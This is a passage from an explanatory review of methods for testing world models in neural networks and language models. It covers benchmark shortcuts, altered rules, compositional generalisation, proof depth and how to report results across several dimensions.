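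Rovai then generated 300 random causal models and asked the same kind of question about each. On 28% of them, the language model gave a value outside the range that any valid causal model could produce. The language model's average error was 0.23, while a simple formula that treats the two outcomes as unrelated had an average error of 0.18 and always stayed within the range. In a separate example, a treatment acted on an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable. No experiment could narrow the direct effect further than between −0.381 and +0.187, so it could be harmful or helpful, but the language model again gave a single value, −0.09.

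This is a recent single-author preprint that tested one language model. Its own method, which reports the whole range, included the true value in all 300 cases, but the way it calculates the range guarantees this. The experiment doesn't establish Rovai's general conclusion that prediction cannot represent uncertainty about how alternative outcomes are connected, since a language model can write "between 29% and 71%". The impossible answers are better evidence of a fault, because they are wrong whatever one assumes about the connection.

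To score unidentified questions fairly, the tester should state the assumptions, allow a range as an answer, and calculate the correct range. One possible score is the length of the overlap between the answer and the correct range, divided by the total length they cover together. In the lever example, an answer of 30% to 50% would score 0.47, an answer of 0% to 100% would score 0.43, and a single number would score 0. Because a single number scores 0 whether or not it lies in the correct range, the tester should also count the answers that fall outside that range.

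### Formal causal questions and word patterns

The best-known formal test of causal reasoning in language models is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It generates questions from causal models, covering all three of Pearl's levels. A typical question describes which variables affect which, gives some probabilities, and has a yes-or-no answer. According to *CRAwDAD* (2025), the commonly used dataset has 10,112 questions, of which 3,792 are counterfactual. These include questions like whether Bob, who scored 85% on a test after drinking coffee, would have scored lower without it.

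Early language models did only slightly better than chance on CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and found that current reasoning models regularly get more than 90% right. A model can't recall memorised answers to new questions, but it can still use patterns that the generator puts into every dataset.

One such pattern is that questions about the average effect of a treatment often begin with the chance of the outcome without the treatment, followed by the chance with it. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time, even when the question contains five more probabilities. The same trick works for counterfactual questions about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it.

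Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features of the text. It averaged 87% across all types of question and reached 100% on one of them. Any claim that a language model reasons causally on CLadder should therefore start from 87%, not from the 50% of a coin flip. (Jin and colleagues had already replaced the nouns with nonsense words, which made almost no difference. That control rules out help from familiar subject matter, but not from the order of the numbers.)

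The random forest had seen CLadder questions in training, so the comparison matters most if the language models had too. Outsiders cannot check this for closed models, but copies of the data are widespread. Clarke and colleagues tested the effect of exposure by training four open models that had probably not seen the data. The models scored 52% to 64% before this training, and all four passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. The largest had roughly ten times as many parameters as the smallest, yet they all improved at about the same rate, which is more typical of picking up a shortcut than of learning to reason.

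Another control is to remove the background conditions and the description of what affects what, so that the questions no longer have a unique answer. The accuracy of five leading models still fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely rely on superficial patterns. The small drop shows that a high score on CLadder doesn't require causal reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how the models answer the complete questions, since a model that reasons properly about those might still guess from the remaining numbers when information is missing and it has to say yes or no.

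Models with high scores on CLadder did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with a similar design and similarly worded questions. The most convincing control for word patterns may therefore be a transfer test: a second set of questions from a different generator, with "cannot be determined" as an allowed answer.

Even without shortcuts, CLadder results would be hard to interpret. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that some of the benchmark's questions presuppose advanced causal inference methods. A wrong answer could come from misreading the causal structure, choosing the wrong formula or making an arithmetic mistake.

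### Changing the rules

The taxi networks' detours changed the route but not the streets, whereas a test of changed rules alters the world itself. Moving the corridor's lever from cell 0 to cell 1 changes four of the 21 transitions, because the two presses in cell 0 now do nothing and the two presses in cell 1 now toggle the gate. A model that ignored the change would still get 17 of the 21 right, or 81%, so it is best to score the changed and unchanged transitions separately. A model that fails on the unchanged ones makes the opposite mistake of altering too much.

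In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this approach with language models. They changed one rule in each of 11 tasks that the models did well. For example, they asked for sums in base 9, where 27 + 15 is 43, and asked whether chess openings were legal with the knights and bishops swapped. Vashishtha and colleagues would call these interventional questions, because they state the new rule and leave no hidden fact to infer. The tests still help determine whether a model has learned a general procedure or one that works only under the usual rules.

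A model might fail such a test because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 28 is 30. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums when it reasoned step by step.

| Base | Sums, no examples (%) | Sums, 16 worked examples (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
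|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 usually interpreted base 9 correctly but got most of the sums wrong. Its higher scores in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, suggest that its accuracy depended partly on how familiar the base was. Memorisation would also explain why accuracy fell less in base 10 as the numbers got longer. On four-digit sums without examples, accuracy was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. Sixteen worked examples closed most of the gap for two-digit sums, so GPT-4 could do much better in an unfamiliar base than its answers without examples implied.

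When Wu and colleagues rewrote logic puzzles so that their premises contradicted common sense, GPT-4's accuracy dropped from 98.8% to 82.7%. All the models tested did better when more of the premises were true in the real world. They also did better when the correct answer matched whether the conclusion was true in the real world, which suggests that they sometimes based their answers on the conclusion alone rather than the argument. To control for this, a tester can use puzzles in which the logically correct answer is the opposite of the common-sense one, and ask the model separately which premise holds in the puzzle.

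These results are dated, as the study is from 2023 and its strongest model was an early version of GPT-4. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not always make the altered task exactly as hard as the original. For example, someone asked for a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key before transposing it, which adds a step.

More recent models still have difficulty with open-ended changes. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests whether they can trace the consequences of a hypothetical premise through several interacting mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, which tend to have more stable mechanisms. No simulator can supply the true answer to such open questions, so the scores depend more on the benchmark's grading method than they would in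 the corridor.

### Exploring a world and then changing it

A tester can state a new rule in words only to a system that understands language. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose a more general protocol, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The agent first explores a world with no goal, reward or time limit, and can reset the world to its starting state at any time. The tester tells the agent what type of test will follow, but not the specific question. The tester then puts the agent in a modified version of the world with a definite objective, and scores only what it does there.

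AutumnBench applies this protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things like plant growth. Each has three tests:

- *masked-frame prediction*, in which the agent sees a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options
- *planning*, in which it must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement
- *change detection*, in which a rule changes during the run and the agent must report the first step at which this shows

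Change detection is closest to counterfactual flexibility, because the agent has to compare what it sees with what would have happened under the old rule. In the corridor, the tester might move the lever while the walker is returning to cell 0. Pressing at cell 0 would look normal, and the walker would see the first sign of the change three steps later, at the gate, or not at all if it never pressed. The test therefore also depends on causal reach, memory and a willingness to experiment.

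Warrier and colleagues report that people scored 90.2% overall. The best of the five models in their main comparison, o3, scored 27.5%. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on masked frames and 19.8% on change detection. Newer models may well do better.

The gap between the human and model scores is probably real, but its exact size means little. To get the human score of 90.2%, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem rather than the average, because many of the 517 participants seemed to make little effort. About one attempt in five would reach or beat that level. The models had one attempt per problem and received the grids as text, while people saw them as moving pictures. Claude 4 Sonnet's score on a subset of the problems ranged from 6% to 26% depending on the wording of the instructions.

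A low score doesn't necessarily indicate a poor world model either. Warrier and colleagues tested a baseline agent with access to the true rules of every world. It had a perfect simulator but didn't use it well enough, and did considerably worse than people on all three tests. Including an agent like this helps to show whether a low score comes from a poor world model or from poor reasoning with a good one.

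The exploration records suggest why the models did poorly. People used about a quarter of their distinct actions to reset the world or wait to see what happened, while every model in the main comparison used less than 7% of its actions this way. People also tended to repeat the same actions after a reset, as one would to test a hypothesis. They triggered 92.5% of the worlds' rules on average, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. Most models scored higher in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules, although the correlations were modest (0.31 to 0.40).

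The models also tended to base their predictions on the original rules, even when their written reasoning acknowledged that what they saw in the test contradicted what they had learned while exploring. This resembles the unwelcome premises in the logic puzzles, except that the new premise came from observation instead of an instruction. A comprehension check can distinguish failing to notice a change from failing to apply it, because a model that has noticed the change can say which rule is different even if it still predicts by the old one.

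## Testing compositional generalisation

Unlike altered-rule tasks, a test of compositional generalisation keeps the world's rules the same and presents familiar parts in a new combination. The tester has to make sure that the parts are familiar to the network and that the combination is new.

This is harder than it sounds, even in the corridor. Suppose every training run starts with the gate closed and includes at most one press in cell 0. The rules "a press opens the gate" and "a press toggles the gate" fit these runs equally well, so a network can learn the first. It will then fail on two presses, which leave the gate closed. Because the network has never encountered a press in cell 0 with the gate open, the second press is a new part as well as a new combination. The failure therefore doesn't show that the network can't combine parts it has learned.

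A fairer test adds training runs that start with the gate open, still with at most one press, and shows the network the starting position. The network might still learn that one or more presses reverse the starting position, which fits every training run but again fails on two presses. This failure is more informative because the training data now include both transitions the network needed to combine.

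### Measuring how new a combination is

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the basic requirement in terms of sets. If P is the set of parts, R the set of rules for combining them and C the set of combinations, then

P_test ⊆ P_train, R_test ⊆ R_train, C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

Every part and rule in the test also occurs in training, but no combination occurs in both.

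Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turn this into a matter of degree. They call the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions are "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". The atoms are the same and equally common in both sets, but the verbs have changed places. A good split keeps the atoms as similar as possible and makes the compounds as different as possible. For both, Keysers and colleagues compute

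divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have nothing in common.

They set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes compound divergence depend more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often. Suppose half of the test questions use one compound and half use another. The compound divergence is 0.13 if the training set contains both in a ratio of 99 to 1, and 0.46 if it contains only the first.

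This method requires knowing how each example was put together, so Keysers and colleagues generated a dataset, CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), from 443 rules. A network must translate its 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, into database queries. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are patterns of several rules applied together. An algorithm builds the training and test sets one example at a time, choosing the example that keeps the two divergences closest to their targets. In the hardest splits, atom divergence is at most 0.02 and compound divergence is about 0.7, so some compounds still occur in both sets.

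Three standard networks answered 97% to 99% of questions correctly on a random split, but averaged only 15% to 19% on the hardest splits. Compound divergence predicted accuracy well (R² of 0.81 to 0.88), while the difference in length between training and test examples predicted it poorly (0.11 to 0.22). Keysers and colleagues advise tuning a network's settings on a random split, because tuning them on the same kind of new combinations as the test would leak information about the test.

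### SCAN, COGS and what came after

The modern tests began with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). The network has to translate each command into a series of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. When the commands were split at random into training and test sets, the best network was 99.8% accurate. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best result was 20.8%. In a third test, networks were trained on "jump" only on its own but on the other verbs in every combination. The best of them got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right.

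The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the left-turn action also occurs inside training commands such as "walk left". The low score for "jump" therefore partly reflects how little the networks had learned about the word itself. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) points out that they had not learned to represent the new verb similarly to known verbs. A follow-up test avoided this problem by recombining only familiar words, as in "jump around right". It confirmed the original conclusion, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019).

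In the COGS dataset (Kim and Linzen, 2020), networks translate English sentences into logical formulas. Accuracy was 96% to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16% to 35% on new combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) separates the new combinations into lexical ones, which put a known word into a known template, and structural ones, which require a new sentence structure. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the logical notation strongly affected performance. A low score may therefore reflect trouble with the answer format, and repeating the test in a second notation would help rule this out.

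Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that practice could remove much of the weakness they had found. They trained a transformer on many small tasks, each with its own invented grammar, so it had to work out what words meant from a few examples. On a new grammar, 82.4% of the transformer's sampled answers followed the rules, compared with 80.7% of people's. A version of the method cut the error rate to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test and 0.87% on the lexical part of COGS. But it got every answer wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the structural part of COGS. It had learned to use new words like familiar ones, but not to produce answers that were longer or structured differently from those in training.

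Other methods had already reached near-perfect scores on these datasets before 2023. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) objects that they need either extra training data or special architectures that nobody has shown to scale. Fu and Liu report more recent results for two ordinary language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), trained on each dataset. Accuracy was 79% to 84% on the hardest CFQ splits and 81% to 84% on COGS, but only 12% to 23% on SCAN's longer sequences. The higher figures came from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct complete answers. This training mainly improved the models' first choice. It made less difference when several attempts counted, so the right answer was often already among the candidates. Both models date from 2024 and are fairly small, so these scores don't show what the strongest current systems can do.

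### Worlds whose missing facts follow from the rest

Detkov and Thomson avoid the ambiguity of the lever by holding out only facts that the rest of the world determines. They use what they call *monoid worlds*, which have a finite number of states and where each action takes every state to exactly one next state. (A monoid is a mathematical structure whose elements combine in sequence, including one element that changes nothing. Here the elements are series of actions.) The corridor, with its seven states and three actions, is a small monoid world.

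A *constraint* is an equality between two series of actions that holds from every state. In the corridor, pressing twice always has the same effect as doing nothing. Stepping left and then right doesn't, because a walker in cell 0 bumps into the wall and then ends up in cell 1. Detkov and Thomson built worlds around five kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Inverse | left and right undo each other |
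| Commutativity | forward then right ends in the same place as right then forward |
| Composition | A then B has the same effect as C, as a parent's parent is a grandparent |
| Periodicity | repeating A three, four or five times leads back to the start |
| Copy | A and B always do the same thing |

The worlds usually had 1,024 states, and the actions were random apart from the constraint. In an inverse world, "left" could take state 17 to state 803, and "right" would then take 803 to 17. The state numbers don't show which states are neighbours. A finite world can satisfy extra constraints by accident, so Detkov and Thomson also searched each world for short unintended equalities and rejected any world that had them.

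A held-out transition is *entailed* if it appears in every world that satisfies the constraint and contains the training transitions. If "left" takes 17 to 803 in training, the inverse constraint entails that "right" takes 803 to 17. In the main experiments, the networks trained on 95% of the transitions, and the other 5% were all entailed.

But the network has to infer the constraint from its training data, so the data must also contain enough evidence for it. If pressing twice has no net effect, the single-press runs in the corridor entail that a second press closes the gate. Those runs are equally consistent with a world where pressing twice has the same effect as pressing once. When Detkov and Thomson varied the amount of evidence in a composition world, their best method recovered 2% of the unseen transitions when 31 training transitions illustrated the constraint, 24% with 256, and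 93% with 922. A test report should therefore state how many examples of the constraint the training data contained.

### Hiding the intermediate states

Detkov and Thomson trained networks on the same paths in two ways. For example, a path might go "left" from state 17 to state 803, then "left" again to state 45.

- In *next-state training*, the network predicts 803 from "17, left", and then predicts 45 from "17, left, 803, left".
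- In *compositional training*, it predicts 803 from "17, left", and then predicts 45 from "17, left, left".

In next-state training, the network can store each transition as a separate fact, because the last two items are enough to predict 45. In compositional training, it has to work out the combined effect of two actions. The two methods are identical on single-step paths.

With two-step paths, next-state training did no better than chance on the inverse, commutativity, composition and periodicity worlds, whether the network was attention-based, recurrent or state-space. It succeeded only in the copy worlds. Compositional training averaged 96% on the inverse, commutativity and composition constraints and 100% on copy, but it failed on periodicity. It also failed there with paths of up to eight steps, which are long enough to complete the cycle, so short paths don't explain the failure.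 Detkov and Thomson tested cycles of three, four and five steps, so their result doesn't cover the lever's cycle of two.

For the inverse constraint, they also checked whether next-state training would work at a larger scale:

| What they varied | Parameters (millions) | States | Training steps | Seen transitions | Unseen transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network width | 0.33–5.57 | 1,024 | 150,000 | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
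| World size | 5.57–10.16 | 1,024–8,192 | 150,000 | 100% | 0.1–0.4% |
| Training time | 10.16 | 8,192 | 15,000–300,000 | 100% | 0.1% |
| Hidden intermediate states | 10.16 | 8,192 | 150,000 | 100% | 97.0% |

All the results for next-state training are consistent with guessing. The final row uses the same world, paths and network as one of the next-state runs, so neither the data nor the network's capacity can explain the difference. This is strong evidence that the training objective matters, but it comes from networks with at most about 10 million parameters.

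In 64% of its errors, the network trained on next states gave the result of a different action from the same state, as if "left" and "right" were the same, though the training data contradicted this almost everywhere. With compositional training, the share was 36%. Fu and Liu found a similar tendency in language models trained to imitate correct answers, which often reproduced a structure common in training when they failed on a new combination. Sorting errors this way helps to distinguish a network that has learned a wrong rule from one that answers at random.

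Testing too early can also give a misleadingly low score. On the inverse world, the compositional transformer had learned all the training transitions after 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to recover half of the unseen ones.

The score for the composition constraint can overstate how well the network combines facts that it learned separately. Suppose the held-out fact is where action C leads from state 17. A training path that applies A and then B from state 17 ends at the answer, so the network only has to learn that C is equivalent to "A then B". Compositional training recovered 92% of the unseen transitions when such paths were present and 50% when they were absent. Next-state training recovered none in either case. The 50% is therefore the better measure of the network's ability to combine facts.

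### Proof depth

These held-out transitions all follow directly from observed ones, but some facts follow only from facts the network must infer first. Detkov and Thomson define the *proof depth* of an unseen transition as the minimum number of rounds of inference needed to derive it with a fixed set of inference rules.

Take a world where "forward" and "right" commute, and suppose three transitions are known:

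- forward takes state 1 to state 0
- right takes state 0 to state 2
- right takes state 1 to state 3

Going forward and then right from state 1 leads to state 2. Going right and then forward must lead there too. Since going right from state 1 leads to state 3, going forward from state 3 must lead to state 2. This derived transition has a proof depth of 1. A transition that can be derived only by using it has a depth of 2.

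The depth depends on the rules, so the rules have to be stated. For example, showing that a chain of eight known links connects two places takes seven rounds if each round can add only one link to a known path, but only three if a round can join any two known paths.

For this experiment, Detkov and Thomson held out 10% of the transitions in commutative worlds and spread them almost evenly over depths 1 to 8. They trained transformers compositionally for 1.5 million steps. With two-step paths, accuracy fell quickly:

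| Proof depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 49% | 15% | 5% | chance |

The same network would score 95% on a test of only depth-1 transitions and about 20% on one spread evenly over all eight depths. A single accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows the depths of the test items.

Longer training paths improved accuracy. Three-step paths raised it by 43 percentage points at depth 2 and by an average of 19 at depths 3 to 8. Four-step paths added another 14 points at depths 3 to 8 and brought accuracy at depth 2 to 95%. On the deepest transitions, accuracy levelled off at around 10% with three-step paths and 20% with four-step paths instead of falling to chance. Detkov and Thomson kept the number of training steps the same, but a longer path includes more predictions, so some of the gain may come from extra training signal.

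The networks learned shallow facts before deep ones. With four-step paths, they reached half of their final accuracy after 26,000 steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. This could mean that the networks build each inference on earlier ones, or that deep facts are just harder to learn. To separate the two, Detkov and Thomson checked whether the network already had the premises right whenever it got a deeper transition right. It lacked the premises for 3% of correct inferences, compared with 11% when the researchers shuffled transitions of the same depth. This is consistent with repeated inference, but only interventions on the activations could show that the network uses one inferred fact to reach the next.

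### Rooms and family trees

Detkov and Thomson then tried both training methods in AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D environment where an agent moves through furnished rooms. Because of collisions, the inverse and commutativity constraints held only about 80% of the time, so they chose held-out steps away from obstacles. The network had to pick the correct next view from those in the dataset. Because neighbouring views look alike, Detkov and Thomson compared the network with a baseline that just shifts the pixels of the current image. They also ran a version that used state labels instead of images.

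| Constraint and data | Pixel shift | Intermediate steps shown | Intermediate steps hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, images | 41% | 50% | 83% |
| Commutativity, images | 44% | 51% | 93% |
| Inverse, state labels | – | chance | 94% |
| Commutativity, state labels | – | chance | 98% |

Most of the 50% and 51% accuracy came from visual similarity and disappeared without the images. Without the baseline, one might conclude from these scores that next-state training had captured half of the room's geometry.

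For language, Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned pretrained models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts from Wikidata about 512 people, whose names they changed. One version of the text named the person in the middle ("Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera"), and the other left her out ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera"). Both versions also included single facts. The models then had to complete held-out statements, such as one about who Dana's grandparent is.

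With the first phrasing, average accuracy was 1% on both inverse relations (predecessor and successor) and composition (grandparents). With the second, it was 45% on inverse relations and 73% on composition. The 73% result has the same weakness as before, since "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" already gives the answer in other words. The 1% result is more surprising, because the models' pretraining data presumably contained the word "grandparent" many times.

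Neither phrasing taught the models to get from "Dana's parent is Ines" to "Ines's child is Dana". Part of the reason may be that a parent can have several children, so "child" isn't the exact inverse of "parent". In an artificial family tree where everyone had one child, models given compositional training were 99% accurate. Accuracy fell to 63% when each parent had a 10% chance of a second child, and to 3% or less when the chance was 75% or higher. Parents in the Wikidata set had 2.5 children on average.

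These results don't show that next-state prediction always produces a poor world model. The monoid worlds have no randomness or hidden state, and their states are arbitrary labels, whereas real observations often contain clues about how states are related. Othello-GPT and the taxi networks also learned by prediction, but they received moves rather than the resulting positions, so their input also left out the intermediate states. The language models had to answer directly from what fine-tuning had stored in their weights, so the study provides little evidence about how a large model combines facts in its prompt.

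### Giving a network more steps

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) studies the other situation, in which each question supplies the facts. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many inferences it can make in sequence. Chen's *depth-recurrent* transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so the tester can add steps without adding parameters. The repeated block has fewer than a million parameters.

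In the clearest experiment, Chen trained the network to decide whether a set of one-way links contained a path from one point to another. Information could cross only one link per step, and the training paths were 1 to 5 links long. Given enough steps, the network scored 100% on paths of up to 8 links but fell to chance (50%) at 10. A transformer with a fixed number of layers scored 77% at 6 links and was at chance by 8.

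Extra steps didn't fix the failure on 10-link paths, but widening the network did. Accuracy rose from chance at a width of 128 to 84% at 256 and 88% to 100% at 384. Chen concludes that capacity limited accuracy at 10 links. This seems right, but no network solved 12-link paths, so greater width may not be enough for longer ones.

The design also allows an unusually good check for shortcuts. After one step, no information can have crossed 12 links, so a network that uses no shortcuts should score at chance, 50%, on 12-link paths. Networks that Chen trained to give an answer after every step scored 65% to 69%, probably by using general features of the graph such as its number of links. They then failed at 10 links even with the greater width. Networks trained only on their final answer scored 50% after one step.

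Accuracy declined differently across tasks. On nested true-or-false expressions, a network trained to a depth of 8 was more than 90% accurate at a depth of 14. On family relations described in shuffled sentences, a network trained on chains of 2 to 5 relations scored about 66% on chains of 6 and 7 and approached chance by 9. A single extrapolation score would hide these differences. The path task gave the network the map's links through its attention mask, so it tested repeated inference over a known map but not whether the network could learn the map.

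### When nobody knows the training data

In generated worlds, researchers can list every training example and prove that a combination is new, which they can't do for most large language models. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) acknowledges that it is difficult to ensure that its "new" combinations were absent from the pretrained models' training data. This problem affects successes more than failures, because earlier exposure could explain a correct answer but hardly explains a wrong one.

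*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) gives evidence that exposure inflates scores. Replacing words in the tests with words absent from pretraining sharply lowered the accuracy of pretrained models, while models without pretraining did about as well as before. However, pretraining can also help for reasons unrelated to exposure. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on code, improved results on SCAN and COGS, which are both in English.

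Invented vocabularies are the simplest partial remedy. They ensure that the exact combination was not in the model's training data, though the pattern may have been common there. They can also make a test understate the model's ability to generalise, because a model may handle an unfamiliar word badly for the same reason that SCAN's networks failed with "jump". A tester should first check that the model can use each invented word in combinations it has been taught.

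Generated worlds further reduce the chance that the model has seen the test before, since their transitions can be random and the tester can make a new world for each test. The type of puzzle may still be familiar. For example, a model that has read many problems about levers that toggle gates doesn't need to work out the rule from the examples. Random constraints chosen after the model's training ended would reduce this advantage.

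Fine-tuning a model on new facts, such as those about the renamed people from Wikidata, tests whether it connects facts stored in its weights. The tester knows exactly which facts are new, but the rules, such as what a grandparent is, are usually not new to the model. The tester also needs permission to train the model, and the test measures the model after that training, which may have changed how it generalises.

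### Should written-out reasoning count?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can split a multi-step inference into single steps. For a question about two presses, a model can write "closed, then open, then closed". Each state it writes becomes part of its input, so it only has to apply one transition at a time. A network that answers immediately has to combine the two presses internally.

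Whether written steps should count depends on what the score is for. To predict how well a system will handle new situations, testers should let it reason as it normally would. If they want to know what the network's internal model can combine by itself, they should require an immediate answer, because written text works as an external memory. It is best to run the test both ways and report the number of reasoning steps allowed and the proof depth of the questions. A model that succeeds only when it writes out its steps has learned the single transitions and can apply them in order, but it has not shown that it can combine them without the text.

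## Combining the five results and guarding against false readings

The five tests give results in different forms, including probabilities, numbers of steps and bits of memory. Reporting only the share of single steps that a network predicts correctly would be simpler, but that number can leave out much of what the tests measure, as three simple predictors for the corridor show.

### Three predictors for the corridor

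Suppose every run starts in cell 0 with the gate closed.

- The *open-gate* predictor ignores the gate and assumes that it is open.
- The *one-way* predictor believes that any press of the lever opens the gate for good.
- The *full* predictor tracks the gate correctly.

On a long random run, the one-way predictor treats the gate as open from the first press onwards, so its predictions then match those of the open-gate predictor. Both are wrong only when the walker steps right from cell 2 with the gate closed, so each scores 95.2%, the same as the gate-ignoring model in earlier sections. The full predictor scores 100%.

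Short, carefully chosen runs separate all three. In the table, the walker presses zero, one or two times and then goes right three times. The last row is the question from the section on counterfactual flexibility. The gate was equally likely to be open or closed at the start, and the walker pressed once and reached cell 3. Where would the walker have ended without the press?

| Test | Open-gate | One-way | Full | Correct answer |
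|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, long random run | 95.2% | 95.2% | 100% | – |
| No press | cell 3 | cell 2 | cell 2 | cell 2 |
| One press | cell 3 | cell 3 | cell 3 | cell 3 |
| Two presses | cell 3 | cell 3 | cell 2 | cell 2 |
| Counterfactual, without the press | cell 3 | cell 2 or 3, equally likely | cell 2 | cell 2 |

The one-way predictor can't answer the counterfactual question because it predicts that a walker who presses will reach cell 3 wherever the gate started, so it can't infer the gate's starting position from the outcome. If the walker had pressed and stopped in cell 2, both faulty predictors would have ruled out that outcome. A counterfactual test should record such cases separately, because a model that can't explain the observed outcome has no sound basis for predicting the alternative.

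Predictors with known faults are also useful for checking the tests. If a set of tests can't tell these three predictors apart, it will miss the same faults in a network.

### Reporting a profile

A profile gives each result in its own unit, next to the result of a perfect model. For the one-way predictor it might look like this:

| Dimension | Measure | One-way predictor | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
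| Structural depth | pairs of histories correctly merged or kept apart | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Causal reach | effect of a press three steps later, with the gate closed / open beforehand | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Memory | longest delay after a single press; accuracy after many presses | no limit; 50% | no limit; 100% |
| Counterfactual flexibility | probability given to the right answer; changed rules | 50%; not tested | 100%; – |
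| Compositional generalisation | accuracy on two presses | 0% | 100% |

The three pairs of histories are (1) "left" and "press", (2) "press" and "press, press", and (3) "left, left" and "press, press". The one-way predictor correctly separates the first pair, but it wrongly merges the second and wrongly separates the third. The open-gate predictor also scores 1 of 3, but it gets only the third pair right, so two models can make different mistakes even when they have the same score on a single dimension.

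The one-way predictor is already wrong about a single press when the gate is open, so the 0% in the last row doesn't show a failure to combine known parts.

### Finding the source of a failure

One defect can lower several scores. Suppose a network has learned all the corridor's rules but forgets each press 10% of the time. After one press, it will be right about the gate 90% of the time. After two, it will be right 82% of the time, because it gives the correct answer if it remembers both presses (81%) or forgets both (1%). It will also get the counterfactual question wrong 10% of the time, because when it forgets the press, it infers that the gate was open from the start. Memory, compositional generalisation and counterfactual flexibility will all seem imperfect, although only memory is. Averaging the three scores would count the same defect three times.

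To find the source, a tester can supply the piece that may be missing and see whether the answer improves.

| What the tester supplies | What was probably wrong if the answer becomes right |
|---|---|
| the gate's present position | tracking the gate |
| a list of all the presses so far | remembering the presses |
| the rule that each press reverses the gate | learning what a press does |
| the gate's starting position, in a counterfactual question | inferring the hidden fact from the outcome |

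A list of presses would correct the forgetful network's prediction but not that of the one-way predictor, which would still conclude that the gate was open. Telling the networks the gate's present position would correct both predictions, so that test alone wouldn't distinguish forgetting from a wrong rule. The tester should also supply a false position. If a network doesn't change its prediction when told that a closed gate is open, it isn't using the information. For a network that doesn't understand language, the tester may need to intervene on its activations instead, with the controls that probes and interventions require.

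Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a larger example in *CivWorldBench*. They tested eleven language models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The game engine records hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilisation is, and can replay a saved game with one thing changed. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol both on its own and with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, but no extra observations. With this help, its accuracy at inferring the hidden rules of a particular world rose from 50% to 70%, where always choosing the most common answer would give 40%. Its accuracy at ranking civilisations by character stayed at 56%, against 50% for guessing.

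Missing knowledge or tools therefore explain much of the first weakness but not the second, though the experiment can't separate the manual's effect from that of the tools. The second was probably due mainly to the limits of the evidence, since even a statistical predictor with privileged information about the civilisations' behaviour reached only 59%.

Checking a model's intermediate predictions can reveal faults even when its final answer is correct. Li, Yu and colleagues asked models to predict intermediate states of the game as well as the outcome. They found that 4.7% to 9.5% of predictions beat a simple extrapolation of trends on the outcome but not on the intermediate states.

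### How an index depends on its scales and weights

*CivWorldBench* also combines its results into an index. It has three levels: forecasting, inferring hidden facts, and predicting the effects of interventions. For each measure, a model's score x becomes

completion = (x − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling estimates the best possible result. The index averages the measures within each level, then gives equal weight to the three levels and to three settings: a view of the whole game, one civilisation's view, and worlds with different rules and maps.

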